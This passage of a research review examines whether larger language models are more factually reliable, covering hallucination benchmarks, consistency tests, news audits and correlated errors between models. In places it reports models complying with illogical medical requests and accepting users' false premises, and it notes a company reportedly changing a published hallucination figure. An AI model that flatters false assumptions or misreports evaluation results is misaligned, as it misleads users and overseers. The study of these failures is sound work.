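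Rates from different tests are not comparable. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% a few hours later. That 2% and the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra come from different tests, so they do not show that the newer model hallucinates about thirty times as often.

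### Things that sound real but do not exist

A question can also have no right answer because it rests on something false. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested this by giving 17 models, with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some contradicted a mathematical result or themselves. Others named a package (ready-made code that programmers download) that nobody had ever published.

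DeepSeek-V3.2, a 671-billion-parameter model, answered one request for the fictional package dotenv-vault-lite with an install command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on that request.

Larger models were much better at recognising impossible requests. When a request violated a theorem or contradicted itself, the failure rate fell from 84% for models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32% for those with at least 80 billion. When a request used a plausible name for something that doesn't exist, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%.

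The closest thing to a test of size alone is a comparison of two OpenAI models that share a training recipe, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B. Both failed on 46% of all requests. The larger model did slightly better on the theoretical requests, failing on 26% rather than 30%, but it failed on 80% of those with plausible invented names, compared with 79% for the smaller model. However, the larger model uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each word and the smaller one 3.6 billion, so they differ much less in computation than in storage, where the difference is almost sixfold.

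The contrast fits Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary facts and facts that follow from rules. A model that has learned why a task is impossible can apply the reason to new cases. But it can't use a rule to work out that nobody has published a package with a particular ordinary name, so it would need to remember nearly all the names that exist. The same difficulty probably arises with plausible titles of papers that nobody wrote, although Dasu and colleagues tested only code.

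However, one large model, MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, failed on only 31% of the plausible names. The models were also rarely overcautious, refusing only one of 1,547 matched requests that they could have fulfilled. In 19% of the failures, a model warned that something might be wrong and then wrote the code anyway. That share was 29% among the three models that failed least often, so some of the remaining failures occur because a model doesn't act on a doubt it has already expressed.

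### Whether longer reasoning helps

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how long 14 models reasoned before answering factual questions without search. They told most of the models to answer only when sure. Longer reasoning, which gives a model more opportunity to check its answer, did not consistently improve accuracy, and several models gave more false answers.

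On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the share of questions that GPT-5 answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points when it reasoned more than eight times as much. For gpt-oss 20B, the share rose by 25 points, and about 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned less. This measure counts wrong answers among all questions, unlike the AA-Omniscience rate.

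Reasoning transcripts suggest how this happens. In one, gpt-oss 20B first proposed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then generated supporting details it could not check and ended up fairly confident in the date, which was wrong. With less reasoning, it had declined to answer the same question.

Grok-3 mini, however, gave fewer wrong answers when it reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, it refused to answer 93% of the questions it no longer got wrong, and answered only 7% correctly. Whether errors rose or fell, longer reasoning mostly changed how willing a model was to answer.

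Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning leaves the parameters unchanged, so it can't supply an arbitrary fact that they don't hold. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning can still help a model recall a fact it has stored. Zhao and colleagues also found that some reasoning can be better than none, though the benefit levels off with more reasoning.

All the models in that experiment date from 2025, but results for later models look similar at the highest effort settings. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard before its October 2026 revision, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy rose only from 66% to 67% between extra high and maximum effort.

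## Whether answers stay the same across wordings, repetitions and long texts

Most of the tests described so far use only one wording of each question. Suppose one reader asks a model whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and another asks whether blood pressure falls in people who take the drug. If the answers conflict, the model has no consistent account of the evidence to report in a synthesis.

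Researchers can check whether a model contradicts itself even when nobody knows the right answer. If two answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one is wrong. A model that contradicts itself on 20% of questions when someone rewords them therefore can't average more than 90% correct across the two wordings. Agreement doesn't show that the answers are right, because a model may repeat a misconception it has learned in every wording.

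### Rewording the question

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four sets of questions: SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts; TruthfulQA, which covers subjects on which many people hold false beliefs; and GSM8K and MATH-500, which contain mathematics problems. They used GPT-4.1-mini to reword each question in several ways, then removed versions that were too close to the original or that automatic checks flagged as changing its meaning. They also turned off randomness in the models' choice of words, so that only the rewording could change an answer.

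They graded answers to the factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They then compared the result for the original wording with the most common result across all the wordings. The table gives the share of questions on which these differed for six models in Qwen3, a family of openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average |
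|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9% | 22% | 18% | 23% | 18% |
| 1.7 billion | 22% | 23% | 11% | 12% | 17% |
| 4 billion | 20% | 19% | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| 8 billion | 16% | 16% | 5% | 8% | 11% |
| 14 billion | 16% | 12% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 32 billion | 15% | 14% | 4% | 6% | 10% |

When questions were reworded, the largest model's results changed about half as often, on average, as the smallest model's. The improvement was greatest in mathematics. On SimpleQA, the share of results that changed fell only from 22% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters to 15% for the one with 32 billion. The smallest model's results changed less on that test because it answered none of the original questions correctly and so had no right answers to lose. Longer reasoning made the models more accurate and more consistent, though many results still changed with the wording.

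Ordinary accuracy scores hide these changes because gains and losses cancel out. On TruthfulQA, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 16.9% both with the original wording and when the researchers took the most common result for each question, but the two results differed on 23% of the questions.

The measure also misses conflicts between wrong answers. A model that dated an event to 1963 under one wording of a question and to 1971 under another would count as consistent if both dates were wrong.

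However, some of the apparent inconsistency may come from faulty rewording. When people checked about 1,250 pairs of questions, they agreed with the automatic checks on 92 to 98% of them, so a few versions probably asked something different. On GSM8K, rewording lowered average accuracy by 3 to 6 points in all 13 models, from the smallest Qwen3 to GPT-4.1. The drop could be this uniform because about one rewritten problem in twenty had lost a necessary detail, or because the models had seen the original problems in training. Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions with stricter checks, so faulty rewording is unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency.

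Voting theory suggests asking a question in many wordings and taking the most common answer. In most cases in this study, the most common result was right slightly less often than the answer to the original wording, and the difference never exceeded 5 points. One reason may be that all the answers come from the same parameters and so share many errors. The vote on the factual questions was also unusually harsh because it lumped all wrong answers together. In the earlier example of 100 writers, "incorrect" would beat "correct" by 60 to 40, even when the right answer was more common than any particular wrong one. Counting each wrong answer separately might have given better results.

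In some cases, at least one alternative wording led the model to the right answer on a further 30% of questions that it had got wrong in the original wording. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models often fail to recall facts they have stored, although each extra wording also gives a model another chance to guess correctly.

Faghih and colleagues tried to recover these answers by having models reword each question themselves before answering. Six of the seven models gave more correct answers on SimpleQA, but by 3 percentage points or less. Meanwhile, GPT-3.5's wrong answers rose from 40% to 68% of all questions, and those of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 48% to 76%, because both models declined to answer much less often. Rewording would therefore make a synthesis from either model worse, since it would add dozens of false statements for every one or two true ones.

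### Answering in one step or several

A model can also answer a question differently when the question is broken into steps. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* with 1,433 questions that each required several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. They asked nine models each question in three ways: directly, with all the steps supplied at once, and with each step as a separate request. For the example above, the steps were to list the founding members, name their capitals and pick the northernmost. The researchers had checked every set of steps by hand, so a model that knew the facts and followed the steps correctly should have reached the same answer each way.

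Larger models were more accurate and more consistent. But on MuSiQue, one of the six collections of questions, consistency reached only 59.7% even among the most capable models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On roughly 40% of those questions, a direct answer and a step-by-step answer conflicted, so at least one of them was wrong. MuSiQue was also the hardest collection for these models. When they were asked directly, GPT-5.1 scored highest, with 54% correct.

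Supplying the steps helped smaller models far more than larger ones. It raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model by as much as 29 points on one of the six collections, while GPT-5.1's accuracy changed by between −8 and +3 points across all six. The most capable models apparently didn't need help with planning, so their errors probably came mostly from missing or wrongly recalled facts.

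Madhwal and colleagues found that having a model answer "I don't know" whenever its direct and step-by-step answers differ catches its errors better than the standard methods they compared. They also report that, in some tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct direct answers matched its step-by-step answers more than 50 times as often as they differed. That ratio overstates how informative agreement is. A model whose two answers match on 95% of all questions would have a ratio of 19 even if agreement were unrelated to correctness. Checking for disagreement also can't catch a false belief that leads to the same wrong answer both ways.

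### Whether a model's statements fit together

Answers to different questions can also conflict. Anyone who accepts that a Golden Retriever is a dog should accept that it is a mammal. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models that have been through only the first stage of training respect such relations.

The researchers gave a model the words "A Golden Retriever is a" and recorded the probabilities of "dog" and "mammal" as the next word. Because many words can reasonably follow, even a perfectly good one may have a low probability. They therefore converted each probability into an estimate of how likely the model is to treat that word as acceptable. Call this estimate p for "dog" and q for "mammal". The rule "if it is a dog, it is a mammal" fails only when "dog" is acceptable and "mammal" is not. Treating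 the two as independent, the probability that the rule holds is

1 − p × (1 − q)

If p and q were both one half, this would be 0.75. A model passes an example if it scores higher than that.

Suppose a small model has p = 0.4 and q = 0.5 (the numbers in this example are invented). It scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 and passes. A larger model with p = 0.95 and q = 0.7 scores 1 − 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.715 and fails, although it gives more support to both true statements. A model that gave each statement only 0.1 would score 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91 and pass.

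The test of transitivity adds a second premise, that every dog is a mammal, and the score for passing rises to 0.875. In three families of models, the larger ones passed less often on both tests:

| Family | Parameters, smallest and largest | Implication | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.27 and 12 billion | 80% and 45% | 81% and 40% |
| Llama 3 | 1 and 8 billion | 69% and 50% | 53% and 35% |
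| Qwen3 | 0.6 and 14 billion | 83% and 64% | 76% and 56% |

The smallest Gemma model gave the broader statement (such as "mammal") more support than the specific one (such as "dog") in 65% of examples, while the largest did so in only 30%. Richardson and colleagues caution that these results do not mean larger models reason worse overall. People who write about Golden Retrievers usually call them dogs, so a model that gets better at predicting human text may well shift its probability from "mammal" to "dog". The test therefore partly measures what people tend to write, rather than what the model would accept if asked.

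The results on negation are harder to explain away. A model passes only if its support is above one half for exactly one of two opposite statements, such as "A Golden Retriever is a dog" and "A Golden Retriever is not a dog", so it can't pass by giving little support to everything. The 12 models each passed on only 16 to 23% of examples, and size made almost no difference. Next-word training doesn't seem to reliably teach models that accepting a statement means rejecting its opposite.

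A synthesis depends on that distinction whenever one trial finds an effect and another finds none. However, these tests used single words, automatically generated sentences and models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about how often a current model, after its later training, would contradict itself in a review article.

### Being right every time

A model can also give different answers to the same request, since most systems choose their words partly at random. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this together with small changes to the question. The exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. A model answers each version four times and gets credit for a family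 only if all 16 answers are right (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, they got credit for an average of 85.8% of families. All five scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, so they had the necessary abilities but did not use them consistently.

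The drop is smaller than it would be if errors were random. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each of 16 independent attempts would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster in certain families, where the models fail repeatedly. Asking again would help less with these errors than with random ones.

More knowledgeable models were not always more consistent either. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, with 92.4% of families, while Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, although Fable is more accurate on AA-Omniscience, the test of stored knowledge. The companies don't publish these models' sizes, so the exam can't show how much scaling contributes to consistency.

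The exam is also a poor guide to written synthesis because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 79 of the 136 families include images. Models often miscounted objects or misjudged positions, directions or paths, and longer reasoning helped much less with these problems than with text and symbols. A model that makes these mistakes may still summarize a clinical trial the same way every time.

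The choice of questions also made errors more likely, because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often a model fails on easy questions in general. There is also no human score for being right every time, because nobody asked the people who checked the original questions to answer all four versions four times. Faisal reports that they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' single-attempt scores.

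### Errors that build up in a long answer

A language model predicts the rest of an answer partly from what it has already written, including any false statements. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examines how accuracy changes within long answers from 11 models in three families, with up to 32 billion parameters.

The largest of the three tests, LongFact++, covered 401 topics. The models answered from stored knowledge, and Anthropic's Claude then split each answer into factual claims and searched the web for evidence on each one. Chakrabarti fitted a curve to estimate the share of unsupported claims at the start and end of a typical answer, and reported the increase as a percentage of the starting share. This relative increase was 14% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 153% for the largest, which is the basis for the paper's claim that bigger models are less reliable.

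Multiplying the starting shares by these increases gives approximate error rates at the end of an answer:

| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Unsupported at the end | Relative rise | Supported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 72% | 14% | 37% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 57% | 49% | 52% |
| 4 billion | 27% | 49% | 87% | 59% |
| 8 billion | 21% | 42% | 97% | 65% |
| 14 billion | 19% | 34% | 82% | 69% |
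| 32 billion | 11% | 28% | 153% | 75% |

Larger models were more accurate at both the start and the end of an answer. On this test, the claim in the paper's title holds only for the relative measure. In absolute terms, the error rate rose by 9 percentage points in the smallest model, 23 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 17 in the largest. The decline was large enough that by the end of an answer, the largest model made unsupported claims about as often as the 4-billion-parameter model did at the start.

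The relative measure also limits how much a weak model can appear to decline. If 63% of a model's first claims are unsupported, that share can rise by at most 59%, to 100%. This limit matters even more for the paper's figure of an up to 39-fold increase in the decline with scale. In the biography test behind that figure, the share of unsupported claims had a relative rise of 6% in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 230% in the 32-billion-parameter version. About 90% of the smaller model's first claims were already unsupported, so the share could have risen by only about 11%.

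On the two smaller tests, the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, did worse than the 14-billion-parameter model. The overall share of supported claims fell from 67% to 65% on the biographies and from 42% to 37% on subjects taken from real chatbot conversations. These tests covered only 64 and 48 subjects, so a small drop could easily be due to chance. From the smallest model to the largest, the share rose from 9% to 65% on the biographies and from 17% to 37% on the chatbot subjects.

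Unsupported claims also tended to follow one another. Chakrabarti looked at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, to reduce the effect of some topics being harder than others. In the smallest Qwen3 model, 80% of claims that followed an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with 74% of those that followed a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the shares were 50% and 29%. The larger model was more accurate in both cases, but an unsupported claim was a stronger sign that the next would also be unsupported.

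To test whether early errors cause later ones, Chakrabarti intervened while models were writing. A larger model from the same family calculated its own probabilities for each next word. Where the two models differed sharply, a program lowered the probability of words on which they disagreed unusually strongly, without changing their average disagreement. This cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74%, so many of the later errors were avoidable without retraining the model. But the method needs a larger model at every step, and some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge.

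The order in which people usually present information may also explain part of the decline. An article about a scientist often starts with her field and main discovery and leaves minor posts and dates for later. A model that imitates this order will end with the facts it is most likely to get wrong, even if its earlier statements are all true. Chakrabarti's analysis allowed for differences between answers but not for later claims being more obscure than earlier ones.

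All these models wrote without documents to consult and without the longer reasoning that current systems use. On LongFact++, a quarter of the claims from the largest Qwen3 model were unsupported, which is far too many for a review article. Retrieval should help if obscure details cause most of the decline, because it can supply them. If a model's own mistakes cause the decline, writing and checking each part separately may work better, so that later parts don't build on earlier errors.

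## Errors that the written record shares

A model can give the same answer to every wording of a question and still be wrong, because it may have learned a mistake consistently. Taking the majority view among writers removes mistakes they make independently but keeps the ones most of them share, and a larger model also learns those shared mistakes more exactly. How much harm this does depends on how often writers make the same mistakes and how many of them later training and retrieval can correct.

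### Popular misconceptions

The best-known evidence that scaling can make a model less truthful is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which dates from the time of GPT-3. It contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Lin and his colleagues reasoned that a larger model would make fewer mistakes that come from learning too little, such as wrong multiplications, but more of the mistakes that people often write down.

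The results fit this prediction. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters answered that it would shatter into a million pieces. The version with 175 billion parameters predicted seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The best model tested avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who could search the internet.

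The test was somewhat unfair to large models. Lin and colleagues screened about half of the questions by trying them on the largest GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right. They also counted "no comment" as truthful, which favoured small models that said little. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where every model had to choose an answer, and they did better on similar questions that involved no misconception. Imitation of common errors therefore probably explains at least part of the result.

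The trend later reversed in some model families. *Quantifying the Capabilities of LLMs across Scale and Precision* (2024) reports that larger Llama 2-Chat and Mistral models were more truthful on the same questions, although the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model did better than the larger one on social myths. Factors other than size may explain the improvement. Developers had further trained the chat models on people's preferences about answers, and Lin and colleagues had suggested that such training would improve truthfulness more than scaling would. The questions had also been public for years, so some models' training data may have included them.

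More recent models can endorse fewer myths than the public does. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, tested 50 popular myths and found that models endorsed significantly fewer of them than people did. Giving the models documents to read reduced the number further. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, found the opposite for autism. On a 30-item questionnaire, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini endorsed more myths than 178 Spanish participants did. Three models and one questionnaire are a small sample, but the conflict suggests that a model's advantage over ordinary people varies with the subject.

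### Results and know-how that never reach print

Most popular misconceptions have been corrected somewhere in print, so a model can in principle learn the corrections, but it can't learn from results that nobody published. Journals and researchers tend to favour positive findings, a pattern known as publication bias. Suppose 100 teams test a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of finding a benefit by luck. About five will find one. If journals publish all five and only three of the other 95, five of the eight published studies will wrongly report a benefit.

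A model that learned this literature perfectly would report that the drug works, and making it larger would not supply the 92 missing studies. A careful reviewer could at least discover that they are missing by checking a public trial register. Failed replications are also at a disadvantage, because hundreds of papers may already have cited the original finding by the time someone repeats the experiment.

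Experts also have practical knowledge that they rarely publish. A biochemist might know that a standard method fails with one supplier's chemicals, or that a certain laboratory's measurements tend to be too high. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) says human scientists are still superior in "tacit experimental understanding". King built some of the first robots to run their own experiments and is optimistic about automating science, so he has little reason to favour human scientists. Still, this is one researcher's judgement, and unwritten knowledge is hard to measure.

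Researchers in some fields probably put more of this informal knowledge online than researchers in others. In a small sample of computer scientists, Li found that at least 43% of models recognised each machine-learning researcher, while hardly any recognised certain researchers who worked on computer systems.

### Retracted papers

A retraction notice, which a journal publishes to warn readers not to rely on a paper any longer, is about as explicit as a correction can be. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested whether models had learned of such retractions. Thelwall chose 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention, including one that claimed superconductivity at close to room temperature. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training text ended. He gave each model the title and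 abstract of each paper and asked whether it had been retracted.

OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B wrongly classified 82% of the retracted papers as not retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%. When a model did identify a retraction, its explanation was usually wrong. The models had learned something, because they classified only 28 sound papers as retracted in almost 49,000 answers. But gpt-oss recognised only four more retractions than Gemma, which has less than a quarter as many parameters.

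In Thelwall's results, a majority vote of the three models would have recognised 23 of the retractions, fewer than the 29 that gpt-oss recognised by itself. All three models missed the same 125 papers.

The models may have stored information about more retractions than this. Their explanations for wrong answers often cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in the abstract, as if the question were about the text provided. Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts from Wikipedia that they have stored. A model with internet access could also look the paper up. But when a model summarises a field from memory, nobody asks it about each paper in turn, so it would probably warn readers about retractions even less often.

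These models also couldn't make up for missing retractions by judging the papers themselves. When Thelwall gave them full papers from eight journals and asked them to identify clear errors in the methods, all three reported some in most papers. Gemma reported them in 97 to 100% of the papers in every journal. A small manual check found that some of these weren't errors and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. A model that reports errors in nearly every paper can't separate strong studies from weak ones, which is necessary for weighing conflicting evidence.

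### Contested questions and agreeable answers

A view can be common among writers without being settled. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models when criminal law begins to protect a person's life, as part of the benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* None of the models chose the answer legal experts had marked correct. The researchers list contested doctrine as the likely cause. If lawyers disagree, a good synthesis would describe the disagreement, but a multiple-choice test rewards a model for ignoring it. The test treats one side as right, as a model does when it states the most common view without qualification.

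Training on people's ratings may introduce a different bias, because people can prefer answers that agree with them and a model may learn to agree. *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths* tested models and people on false beliefs about the brain. The models were better at rejecting these myths when each was stated on its own, but they often failed to correct the same myths when a user's practical question assumed them, such as a teacher's request for exercises for the left half of the brain. Telling the models to correct unsupported assumptions reduced the problem, so they had the right information but didn't provide it without that instruction.

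Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports similar behaviour in medicine. Models such as GPT-4 consistently complied with illogical requests that would produce false medical information, even though they had enough knowledge to object. Neither study separates the effect of human ratings from that of the rest of the training, so the cause is still partly a guess. Someone who wants a synthesis can therefore get a less accurate answer by asking a leading question than by asking a neutral one.

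### When the answer has changed

A model's stored knowledge stops at its training cutoff, the date of the last text it learned from. Manrique and colleagues gave their models no access to the internet, and recent law was among the hardest material. Only one of the 15 models correctly answered a multiple-choice question about a 2024 ruling on job security. The hardest question requiring a written answer was which judge wrote a 2025 ruling.

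Some questions were hard for reasons other than age. Four of the ten hardest written questions asked for article numbers in a 2022 law, which is old enough for most of the models to have seen it. Another asked who decided a case in 2003. These details are probably hard because few texts repeat them, and new law has the same disadvantage until people have written about it.

Even when a correction comes before the training cutoff, older text may outnumber it. Suppose that 1,000 documents recommend a treatment, a large trial then shows that it does harm, and 100 documents report the change before the cutoff. The old advice outnumbers the new ten to one, and adding more old text makes the ratio worse. A model can learn that later documents overrule earlier ones, but a question such as "What is the best treatment?" contains no date to prompt it to apply that rule.

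Retrieval is the natural fix for outdated information, provided that the system searches when it needs to and uses what it finds. The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that in 2025 an assistant still named Francis as the current Pope months after his death, an error that any news site would have corrected.

### Audits of chatbots on the news

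That example comes from a large test by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries checked how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's.

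The 45% can include true answers that cite the wrong article, or none, so it is not an error rate. The journalists were also judging how rival products used their own organisations' work, and nobody asked a person the same questions for comparison. The figure is ageing too, though Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still using it to argue for regulation in July 2026. Answers had already been improving. Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* reports that the share with significant problems in the BBC's part of the test fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

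NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, runs a narrower test of whether chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading online. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten leading chatbots repeated such claims in 35% of their responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as they began searching the web. Among the responses that gave an answer, the share with false claims therefore rose from 26% to 35%. The share of all responses that neither repeated the claim nor declined also rose, from 51% to 65%, so the chatbots became more useful even though they were wrong more often.

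The results varied widely between chatbots that could all search the web. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Inflection's chatbot repeated false claims 57% of the time, Perplexity's 47% and Gemini 17%. Searching seems to help only if the system can tell good sources from bad ones. This is hardest when a story is new, because the people spreading a falsehood may be the only ones who have written about it.

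Later rounds were better, with NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reporting a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia that had first appeared in the previous nine months. The chatbots mostly debunked them. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that they did so more reliably than the search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. Many of these stories were probably too recent to be in the models' training text, so much of the chatbots' success likely came from retrieval and from how developers had taught the systems to use it.

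Chatbots' accuracy still depends heavily on how a question is worded. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on emerging news, in which accuracy varied substantially between regions and fell sharply when the question itself was flawed. Audits can also test different versions of a chatbot from the ones most people use. When the British charity Full Fact criticised several chatbots, Google objected that the charity had used a developer channel to test outdated Gemini models, and said the public version consistently debunked the same claims.

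### Whether several models give several opinions

A reader who doubts one model's answer can ask other models, but they often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set, compared with 33% for random choice, and 42% of the time on the other, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

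Part of this pattern may come from the questions. Accurate models miss mainly the hardest ones, which often include a tempting wrong option. If the official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the right one and researchers will count it as a shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for mistaken official answers in questions that call for rough numerical estimates. The errors of 15 small models had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Only 5.5% of the official answers looked doubtful, and removing them changed the results little. Errors were no more alike among models from the same family than among the rest, so the most likely causes are similar training text and the questions themselves.

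Forecasts of real events gave a comparable figure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for averaging correlated estimates, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1. The real gap may be smaller, because the human figures come from different questions, and an event that nobody could have foreseen pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

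In the Colombian test, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. But the average model scored about 75%, so the vote would have helped anyone who didn't know in advance which model was best. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, though with 15 models and four options, some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses.

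Voting works much better when wrong answers differ from one another. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model produce 12 answers to each question, then compared choosing that model's most common answer with choosing the answer that four models from different companies most agreed on.

| Test | One model's most common answer | Agreement between models | All models give the same wrong answer |
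|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 14.3% |

The large gain on AIME amounts to six of 30 questions. The last column matters more for a synthesis, because it gives the share of questions on which a unanimous panel would mislead the reader. Liu's analysis splits that share into how often all four models are wrong and how likely each wrong model is to make the most tempting mistake. If all four are wrong on 20% of questions and each then has an 80% chance of making that mistake, they all make it on 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8%, of questions. If the chance is 30%, they all make it on less than 0.2% of questions.

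Liu attributes the 14.3% to MMLU-Pro's ten answer options, but more options should make accidental matches rarer. Shared misconceptions or faulty official answers seem more likely explanations. The science and knowledge scores are also surprisingly low for such capable models, so the grading program may have misread some answers.

Models' errors on obscure facts are more like their errors in mathematics. Li compared models' wrong answers to 400 of his harder open-ended questions. For pairs of models from different companies, the median share of matching wrong answers was zero and the mean was 2%. This is compatible with the studies of multiple-choice questions, because a popular misconception makes every model more likely to give the same wrong answer, while a model that has never learned when a museum opened can invent any of hundreds of years.

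Agreement between models is therefore strong evidence on the questions where each model is weakest. Suppose two unrelated models each know 30% of a set of obscure facts, independently of each other, and guess at the rest. Both know the answer to 9% of the questions. Both guess on 49%, and if those guesses match on a wrong answer 2% of the time, the models give the same wrong answer on about 1% of all the questions. So when they agree, they are right about nine times out of ten. On a widespread misconception, however, asking a third and fourth model may add almost no evidence.

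### AI-written text in the training data

This advantage on obscure facts depends on models having learned from different sources, and it is becoming less certain that they have. Li compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different companies and found a few that shared far more wrong answers than chance would explain. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 was paired with GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two other models, and in each pair the two models gave the same wrong answer on 36 to 50% of the questions they both got wrong. Li thinks this is because Baidu trained ERNIE partly on text written by several other models. Llama 3.1 70B also shared wrong answers with an unusual number of models, probably because many developers used it to produce training text in 2024.

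These are inferences from small samples. GPT-5 and Grok-4 also looked suspiciously alike, giving the same wrong answer to eight questions, but only 21 questions were available for that comparison. The companies have not published enough about their training data to settle the matter. If Li is right, though, several models can appear to confirm a date that another model made up.

Published text has the same problem when its writers use AI. NPR reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has been publishing more articles as propagandists turn to generative AI. A hundred articles made from one false story add no evidence for it, but a model that learns from frequency may give them the weight of a hundred independent sources.

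### Reliable sources and fallible experts

Defenders of scaling can reply that a model doesn't have to weight every text equally. It can learn that medical journals and rumour sites disagree about vaccines, and which of the two later events tend to support. The results on psychological myths fit this view, since a model that only echoed public opinion would have repeated as many myths as the public believes. But people often write about a myth to debunk it, so the written record may be more accurate than the average person, and a model could outperform the public just by repeating that record.

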